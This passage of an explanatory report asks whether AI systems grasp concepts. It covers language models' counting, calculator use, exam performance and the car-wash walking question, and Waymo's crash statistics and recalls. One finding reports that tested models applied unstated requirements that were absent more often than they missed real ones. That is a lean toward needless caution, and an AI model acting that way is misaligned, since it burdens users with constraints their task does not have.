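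Written reasoning doesn't help with counting in the same way. Dai and Fan attribute this to the lack of landmarks in a row of identical letters. In a list of equalities, a model can write "a equals c" and then search for the next statement that mentions c. If it writes "150 so far" while counting letters, nothing in the row shows which letter was number 150. A person could solve this by crossing off each letter, but a model can't mark the text it has received.

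Other tasks in the study support this. Claude Sonnet 5 could count only 89 letters, but it could follow a chain of about 300 links in which each word pointed to the next, and apply 320 additions and subtractions to a running total. When models tracked objects that swapped places, reasoning multiplied the length they could handle by a median of 4.6, but it multiplied the same models' counting capacity by only 1.07.

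Whether counting and other tasks compete for the same working memory is less clear. In five repeated trials, Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity fell from about 95 to 63 when it also had to follow a chain of links. The same chain had no clear effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most other added tasks made little difference to either model.

### Would a calculator settle the matter?

One reply is that these errors don't matter if the model can use a calculator. Accountants use calculators too, and nobody judges them by their mental arithmetic. A model that writes a correct one-line program to count letters will get the right total even for a million letters.

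Giving models a calculator largely fixes their errors in simple arithmetic. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked models to square numbers with 22 digits on average. Most of the open models solved almost none of these without help, but four of the six solved nearly all of them with a calculator.

The calculator helped much less when the model had to work out which calculation to do. Gemma 3 27B got essentially every plain multiplication right by using the calculator each time. On school word problems with large numbers, it used the calculator 94% of the time and got 56% right. None of the six open models scored above 65% on those problems when it could choose whether to use the calculator. A limit of 512 tokens per answer may have lowered these scores somewhat.

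A model also has to recognise when it needs a calculator. GPT-5.5 omitted many calculator calls that would have corrected its answers to word problems. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that smaller open models made the wrong choice about whether to use a calculator on 26.5 to 54% of arithmetic questions. Some of these mistakes were unnecessary calls, which waste only a little time, but Llama 3.2 3B failed to use a calculator when it needed one on 39% of the questions.

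It may be possible to improve models' decisions about when to call a tool. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' internal activity to predict which questions the models would get wrong without help. For most of the open models, the classifier was more accurate than asking the model itself.

The calculator or program also needs the right input. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of letters into a tool without counting them. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied accurately up to 420 letters and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. Beyond that, Gemini left out whole blocks and Claude repeated some letters. A program that counted these copies correctly would still return the wrong total. Developers can avoid this by letting the program read the original file, so the model doesn't have to copy it.

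Access to tools also affects whether these errors show that a model lacks a concept. A model that can write a program to count any symbol, and runs it when needed, has much of the concept of counting as this report defines it, even if it miscounts 100 letters without one. The program doesn't help if the model fails to recognize that a problem involves counting. For example, it might assume that a list has 50 entries and base the rest of its work on that number without running the program to check.

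## Do high exam scores show that a language model can apply a concept?

GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, can correctly explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked it to write in that scheme, and it produced words that don't rhyme. When they asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly answered no.

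A person who gave that explanation could almost certainly find a rhyme. Exams rely on this, because a student who answers a few well-chosen questions can usually handle many others. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, a high score on the same exam is weaker evidence that a model can apply the concept.

### Why exams work for people

An exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept. A teacher can't ask a student to judge every poem, so the teacher might ask for the definition of a haiku and then ask whether a few poems are haikus. This usually works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way.

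To state this formally, let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that labels each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be all the interpretations that people might have. A keystone set $S$ is then a minimal set of questions that a person can get entirely right only by having the correct interpretation:

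$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

Suppose people only make two mistakes about haikus. Some believe the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem counts. A teacher can catch both mistakes with a keystone set of just one question, which asks whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, because both groups will wrongly say yes.

Suppose a model counts syllables correctly but rejects any poem that contains the letter z. It passes the teacher's test because it rejects the 5-8-5 poem, but it also rejects a valid haiku about a zebra. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake Potemkin villages. In symbols, $f(x) = f^*(x)$ for every $x$ in $S$, but $f \neq f^*$. Each string that the model labels wrongly is a "potemkin".

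A human exam is valid for language models when the set of interpretations they might have, $\mathcal{F}_l$, equals the set people might have, $\mathcal{F}_h$. It is also valid when $\mathcal{F}_l \subseteq \mathcal{F}_h$, because every model misunderstanding is then one that people also have. An exam might happen to catch a misunderstanding that no person has, but its success with people doesn't guarantee this, because its designers chose the questions to catch human mistakes.

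A model with a high score should do well on further questions drawn in the same way, but it may not be able to use the concept in other tasks.

### Defining 32 concepts and applying them

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and 94.2% of the models' definitions were correct. They then gave each model three kinds of task on the concepts it had defined correctly:

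- Classify an example, such as deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
- Generate an example that meets certain constraints.
- Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit the concept, such as completing a haiku with a missing section.

| Model | Classifying: published rate | Classifying: share wrong | Generating: share wrong | Editing: share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
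| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The published classification rates are twice the actual error rates. Guessing on yes-or-no questions gives wrong answers half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rates so that a score of 1 would match guessing. The overall rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of answers were wrong. They didn't double the rates in the other two columns, where guessing wouldn't produce a correct answer half the time. Classification therefore has the lowest error rate of the three tasks even though its published rate is the highest, but 27.5% is still more than half the 50% error rate expected from guessing.

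The researchers simulated stricter exams that required several correct classifications as well as a definition. Models that passed did only modestly better on further examples.

The researchers also checked whether the models had consistent but mistaken ideas. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, and in a separate conversation the researchers asked it whether the text was an example. GPT-4o was inconsistent 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was inconsistent only 2% of the time but failed more than half of the editing tasks, so consistency is not enough to show that a model applies a concept correctly.

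A similar check started from MMLU exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them and then graded its own answers. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but did not accept this answer when grading. Across all the models, the grades were wrong or inconsistent with the intended answer about 31% of the time.

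### How much do these failure rates show?

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* points out that the study has no human comparison. Students also memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition isn't a true keystone even for people. This is a strong objection to the study's choice of exam. The post's author still doubts that people would fail 20 to 30% of the tasks, which is the post's estimate of the models' failure rate. That estimate is too low for generating and editing, because the post halves all three rates although the researchers had doubled only one.

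Some of the failures may have little to do with the concept. In the literary generation tasks, a model had to combine the technique with a theme, a required word and a rule such as using no adjectives, so it could write a good paradox and still miss one of the other requirements. For psychological biases, the researchers used Reddit posts labelled by majority vote among three psychologists, and whether a post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of judgement.

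The formal definition is also strict. If $f$ differs from $f^*$ on even one string, the model doesn't have the correct interpretation, and a person who carelessly misjudged one poem would fail too. The failure rates are more informative than the label "potemkin", and they are too high to dismiss as occasional carelessness. But all seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are poor estimates for late-2026 models.

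### Changing the numbers in school mathematics problems

In an earlier study, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K into templates. They generated 50 versions of each question by changing the names and numbers but keeping the steps needed to solve it. A pupil who understood the original question should be able to solve the other versions.

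Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the models' training data.

Adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered scores far more, by up to 65%. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models couldn't do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated steps from their training data.

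The study soon met statistical objections, including a call for more careful analysis of such results in *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024). One model's best and worst scores across the 50 sets of 100 questions differed by more than 12 points, and another's by around 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues found these gaps notable because the reasoning steps were the same in every set. But if a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18 points. The difference would be smaller if some questions were much easier than others, but gaps of 12 to 15 points are unsurprising for any solver that makes this many mistakes.

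Chance is a less convincing explanation for 21 of 25 models doing better on the originals. If the changes made no difference, only about half would have done better. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so these aren't 25 independent tests. If those originals happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, most models would do better on them.

Some of the supposedly irrelevant clauses may also have been relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original clauses weren't available, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, which caused drops similar to those in the first study. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 clauses it judged clearly irrelevant to the answer.

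In a typical rejected clause, the items had been on sale for €12 the month before, so a solver might reasonably wonder which price to use. In one that passed, some of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls, which can't change how many children there are. On questions with clauses that passed, the models' scores fell by only 0 to 2 points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

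That is good evidence against the original interpretation, particularly because it includes the same version of GPT-4o. If GPT-4o did badly only when a clause was ambiguous, its 32-point fall doesn't show that it couldn't tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, because GPT-5.5 might have rejected some clauses because they misled it as they had misled the other models. However, a second selection by Opus 4.6 kept about three times as many clauses and gave the same result. A sample of 117 questions could also miss a drop of a few points.

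### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each of 53 models ten times whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Only five chose driving, the correct answer, every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Thirty-three models never got it right, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model. They usually explained that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel.

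Of 10,000 people who answered the same question by choosing one of the two options, 71.5% chose driving. The other 28.5% probably know that a car has to be at the car wash and answered without thinking much about it. A model that fails ten times out of ten has a more systematic problem, but ten runs of one question test only one wording of one case.

A correct answer can be misleading too. Perplexity's model Sonar initially recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In ten later runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking each time.

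*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 questions of this sort, five in each of 20 categories. One question asks whether to look up troubleshooting steps online or call the internet provider when the connection is down. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, averaged 80.3%, but its scores ranged from 100% in five categories to 40% on questions about what someone can see from a given position. The models averaged 40% on questions like the car-wash one, which were among the hardest.

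Repeated runs also showed that the models' knowledge was less reliable than their average scores suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave correct answers 74% of the time but got only 58% of the questions right in every run. Tang had no formal human comparison, though. Every model also got the same three questions wrong in every run, which may reflect a gap the models share or expected answers that are debatable.

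### Absent knowledge or unused knowledge?

The usual explanation for the car-wash error is salience. The question states the distance but not that the car has to make the trip, so the models compare ways for a person to travel 50 metres. On this account, the models have the relevant knowledge but don't use it.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 different sets of instructions before asking it a 100-metre version of the question, with 20 trials per set.

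| Instructions and information given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The same role, plus facts about the user and car | 6 of 20 |
| The same role, plus steps for reasoning | 17 of 20 |
| The role, the steps and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 |

The reasoning steps were to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, and they gave the model no new facts about cars. In all 17 successes with the role and steps alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the person getting there. Giving the model the fact that the car was parked in the driveway often wasn't enough for it to succeed.

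The model could also correct itself. When it had no added instructions and recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model changed its answer 95% of the time. The question is leading, but following the hint requires knowing why the car has to be at the car wash.

The improvement depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. In Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when given the role and reasoning steps. When Jo placed the same steps inside the long instructions of a job-interview coaching product, the model got 0 out of 20 right with one version of the prompt and 6 out of 20 with another. The product's instructions encouraged the model to lead with its main point, so it often gave an answer before working through the steps. In one response, it recommended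 walking and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, looked for the same pattern in 1,145 impossible requests, such as plans to carry water in a slotted spoon or pay with a photograph of banknotes. Each request included numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and rejected the plan only 54.8% of the time. The researchers selected requests that a model had already failed, so this result doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

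Wu and colleagues then took cases in which four of the models had gone along with an impossible request and asked about the underlying fact directly, without the surrounding task. The models answered correctly in over 90% of these cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and the task suppresses it. But they retested only responses in which the model had mentioned the problem before complying. The models were much more likely to know the relevant fact in these cases than in the many where they never mentioned the problem, so the result doesn't show how often they lacked it.

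The evidence strongly suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had the knowledge it needed for the car-wash question but didn't use it. The model could explain why the car had to be there, and could act on that fact after a small change to the prompt. It still didn't have the whole concept, since having a concept includes using it to accomplish a task. This gap is easier to fix than KataGo's trouble with rings, but a user who has overlooked that the car needs to be there is unlikely to add instructions that would help the model notice it.

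### Would the answer change if the car could stay at home?

A model might recommend driving to the car wash because the car has to be there, or because it tends to recommend driving. Changing the purpose of the trip helps distinguish between these explanations. If the user only wants to buy a gift card there, walking is the better answer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, used comparisons like this. They first measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking to driving at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For a distance $d$, the preference is

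$$s(d) = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive})$$

so a positive value favours walking. For a trip to a coffee shop, $s$ should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash it should be negative at every distance, and there is no reason for it to depend on the distance. Instead, the two curves had much the same shape:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The need to bring the car shifted the models' preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount, but distance still had a large effect. Six models favoured walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

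The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance. It only weakly favoured walking to the coffee shop, even from 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to produce the right answer. In Wunderlich's test, which used different wording, the same model was right only once in ten attempts. These measurements concern immediate answers, and the models might have done better with written reasoning.

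Li and colleagues also tested ten models, as they stood in July 2026, on 100 minimal pairs. The two questions in a minimal pair differ only in the feature a concept depends on, so they have different correct answers. Only one question in each pair has a hidden requirement. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp reverses the answer, because the couch is too heavy to carry. The table shows how often some of the models chose the action that would satisfy the requirement, such as driving.

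| | When the requirement applied | When it didn't apply | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

A model that always chose the cautious action would score 100% on an exam with only the first kind of question, but its difference would be zero. Opus 4.6 ranked first on those questions but fourth by the difference. All ten models applied a requirement that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one.

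Most prompts intended to improve the models' reasoning didn't help them tell the two kinds of question apart. In the main analysis, only one of twelve combinations of model and prompt produced a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small. This is a reason to be cautious about Jo's 20 out of 20, because Jo didn't include a version in which walking was correct. But Sonnet 4.5 usually wrote down that the car had to get to the car wash, so its improvement probably didn't come just from a general preference for driving.

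The models still did worst when an object had to be present at the destination. They chose the right action in 73% of such cases, compared with at least 92% for every other type of requirement. GPT-5.4 was right in only 47% of them. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters overall. The human score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. Even so, the result suggests that a language model can usually recognise an unstated requirement and ignore it when it no longer applies.

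## What do self-driving crash rates leave out?

Waymo runs taxis without human drivers in several American cities. According to its published safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles in the same places. By that estimate, Waymo's rate is 82% lower, which amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes over the full distance.

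Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo also issued recalls because its cars drove past stopped school buses, entered closed freeway lanes and moved off after a police officer had signalled them to stop. These failures have little effect on the 82% figure, which counts only crashes that injured someone and leaves out freeways. The figure also averages over all the miles driven, very few of which involve a school bus or a police officer directing traffic.

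### How good is the comparison with people?

Waymo builds its human baseline from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. It then raises the human crash rate, since an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

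That last correction raises the human baseline by nearly half. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that set off an airbag, and its rate for those crashes is also 82% lower than the human rate.

The human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers as well as old cars. Waymo acknowledges that it compares its cars with the drivers now on the road, not with only the sober and attentive ones. The age of the cars doesn't seem to explain much of the difference in crash rates. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

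Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent body funded by insurers, used another method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They point out that corrections like Waymo's assume that the crashes people don't report resemble the minor ones that self-driving companies must report. Instead, they read the description of each self-driving crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found that Waymo's rate of such crashes up to the end of 2024 was 68% lower than human drivers'.

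This result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles and varies a lot between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies count different kinds of crash and the IIHS baseline covers whole urban areas without giving extra weight to dense districts. In both studies, Waymo's cars crash much less often overall.

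Neither study shows how the cars compare on deaths, which are much rarer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how many miles such a comparison needs in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse takes

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

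without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need over 12 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, about 32 times Waymo's total. Waymo accordingly publishes no separate comparison for deaths. Its mileage is ample for injury crashes.

Waymo also argues that its crash rates couldn't be so much lower than people's if its cars were unable to handle many of the challenging situations that people handle. The argument is sound for situations that are both common and dangerous. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that the baseline predicts, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. Cars that couldn't deal with crossing traffic would not have that record. But crash rates give little evidence of how the cars handle situations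 that are rare, or in which a mistake seldom injures anyone.

### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, drivers must stop and wait until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, close to students getting off.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. According to its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

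Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December and explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software includes features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It had already installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

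The school district in Austin, Texas, counted more cases. A letter of 20 November from its lawyers, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin Independent School District, 2025), lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. The cars involved may not have received the updates yet, which weakens the evidence that the updates failed.

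In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA has not yet determined whether the correction was inadequate or the later incidents had some other cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, is also examining an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 and others like it.

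Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). Both statements can be true if the failures continued through the winter and then became rarer. But the months since March include the summer holidays, and somebody has to record a violation before it can lead to a citation. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the known cases are probably a small part of the total, because many places have no enforcement cameras on their buses.

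### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a freeway ramp closure sign and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

These 13 entries led Waymo to recall 3,871 cars in June. Waymo attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The new software was meant to recognise the zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures in advance. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

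The correction didn't prevent further incidents in closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. The next day, a car tried to overtake police who were holding back freeway traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

California then barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and issued a new recall covering 4,488 cars. By 30 November it still had no permanent fix. It reports no collisions or injuries from these events.

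Nobody could have foreseen this from the crash comparison, which Waymo limits to surface streets because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison.

### Police hand signals

Waymo recalled the same 4,488 cars a second time on the same day in November. A car that had stopped at an officer's signal could then enter the intersection without permission, according to 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026).

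The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes how a Waymo car had been obeying an officer when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Any driver knows that an instruction to stop still applies when a van passes in front of the person who gave it. The car may have treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of sight, but the published accounts don't establish that. Waymo completed the correction on 6 November, too recently to tell whether it works.

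### Failures per encounter

To tell whether a car can handle school buses, we have to divide its failures by the number of times it had to wait for a bus, not by the miles it drove. Waymo hasn't published how often its cars have to wait for school buses. In January 2026 it said only that they safely navigate "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week (Carrier Management, 2026). The calculation below therefore relies on three assumptions. One is that Austin accounts for 8% of Waymo's driving, which is close to its share of the miles up to June 2026.

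| One week in Austin, autumn 2025 | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 160,000 | Two million nationally (reported), 8% in Austin (assumed) |
| School-bus encounters | 240 | 3,000 nationally (assumed), 8% in Austin |
| Encounters in which the car had to wait | 60 | A quarter of encounters (assumed) |
| Violations | 1.5 | The school district's count |

On these figures, the cars commit one violation every 107,000 miles, which is several years of driving for most people. But they fail one time in 40 when they have to wait for a school bus. If there were 9,000 such encounters a week nationally, the failure rate would be one in 120. Violations that no camera recorded would raise that rate.

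The effect on the crash rate depends on three quantities:

$$\frac{\text{injury crashes}}{\text{mile}} = \frac{\text{waits}}{\text{mile}} \times \frac{\text{failures}}{\text{wait}} \times \frac{\text{injury crashes}}{\text{failure}}$$

Sixty waits in 160,000 miles is 375 per million miles. At one violation per 40 waits, that is about 9.4 violations per million miles. If we also assume that one violation in 1,000 injures somebody, the violations would add about 0.009 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate in Austin is 0.52, which is 84% below the human baseline of 3.25 there. With the added crashes, the reduction would still round to 84%.

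If the cars never waited for a stopped school bus, they would cause another 0.375 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would rise to about 0.9, still more than 70% below the human rate.

Measuring this failure rate would take far less driving than measuring a death rate. The rule of three requires 300 trials for a 1% bound, and at 60 waits a week, Austin alone would provide that many in five weeks.

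A fair comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers should count violations per stopped school bus encountered. Waymo says it is confident that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. Austin's schools recorded thousands of violations in the school year, most of them by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet, but human drivers also encounter far more of the buses. If Waymo's cars committed 0.5% of the violations and accounted for 0.1% of the encounters, they would be about five times as likely as human drivers to commit a violation when they met a stopped bus.

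### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Every time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't use her earlier movement to predict that she was crossing the road. It usually predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane.

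The NTSB found that Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency action for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car struck the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. The safety operator at the wheel had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

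Perception clearly failed here, but a driver can see that an object is moving into the car's path without identifying it. The more basic faults were that the software lost track of the pedestrian's movement whenever it changed her label, and that its designers had not provided for people crossing outside crosswalks. This is common enough in everyday traffic that any driver expects it.

### What caused Waymo's failures?

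Poor perception explains some of the freeway cases, since Waymo itself cites a failure to recognise construction zones. It explains the others less well, because the cars had usually stopped or slowed for the school bus before passing it, and had stopped for the officer before moving off. An earlier recall, in May 2026, followed the same pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, cars that detected a flooded lane that might be impassable would slow down but not stop. In all three cases, the software detected the bus, the officer or the flooding but did too little in response, much as language models can have the information that a car must be at the car wash and still recommend walking.

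An out-of-date map may have contributed in Phoenix, where the closures were planned and Waymo responded partly by improving its advance information. But a human driver with an old map would still obey a sign closing the ramp. An old map also doesn't explain why cars drove between cones in the Bay Area.

The school-bus failures came partly from a deliberate choice. Waymo wanted its cars to keep out of the way of buses, which is sensible in most traffic, but it didn't intend this rule to override the duty to wait for a stopped school bus. Its correction gave the duty to wait priority. On this account, the software had both rules but ranked them wrongly. Someone who understands why traffic stops for a school bus wouldn't think the bus was waiting for them to leave.

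The fault also arose in an update that Waymo presumably expected to improve its cars. Waymo says its features for keeping out of the way of buses had not caused this behaviour before the update. So a software update can remove an ability from a whole fleet without visibly changing the crash rate.

The repeated failures after each correction are the best reason to suspect a problem broader than a wrongly ranked rule. If Waymo fixed the ranking in November 2025 and most of the known violations came later, either the fix was incomplete or the cars also fail around school buses for other reasons. The freeway record looks similar, with at least 13 entries into closed lanes before the June correction and 11 after the summer. But it is impossible to tell whether the failure rate fell without knowing how many closed lanes the cars encountered in each period. For example, 11 failures in 10,000 encounters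 would be a large improvement on 13 in 1,000.

The evidence that the software lacks a concept is fairly strong for closed freeway lanes, where errors continued across two regions and two software versions. It is moderate for school buses, and there is too little information to judge for hand signals.

### Does it matter if fewer people get hurt?

A defender of Waymo can accept all this and reply that its cars still injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Human drivers have failings too, such as driving drunk and reading messages at the wheel. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which introducing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. If the choice were between Waymo's current cars and the average driver, the crash data would be enough to justify choosing the cars for city streets.

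The reply is right about that choice, but regulators rarely face it. They can keep the cars on city streets and take them off freeways, as California did, or restrict them near schools at certain hours, as Austin's school district demanded. These measures keep most of the benefit, but to use them regulators need to know the failure rate for a particular kind of case, which the average doesn't provide.

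The average also covers everyone's risk, while some gaps mainly endanger a few people. A motorway repair crew meets Waymo's cars almost entirely in closed lanes, so the crew's risk depends on how the cars behave there and isn't reduced by their excellent record at intersections.

Every car in the fleet also runs much the same software, so a fault can spread further than one human driver's mistake. The update of August 2025 gave about 3,000 cars the same fault in reading school buses within weeks. Shared software also lets Waymo correct all its cars within days, as it tried to do that November, whereas nobody can retrain every human driver.

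## When does a failure show a missing concept and not a slip?

People who have a concept still make mistakes with it. Most of the healthy adults described earlier who got a simple sum wrong could add. A failure by an AI system is, on its own, equally weak evidence that it lacks a concept. Whether the concept is missing depends on how the system does on variations of the same case.

### Five checks

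1. Is the failure systematic across cases of the same kind? A system that errs only now and then will almost never fail ten different cases in a row, so a run of failures like that rules out chance. Asking the same question ten times isn't enough, because the trouble may lie in that one question.
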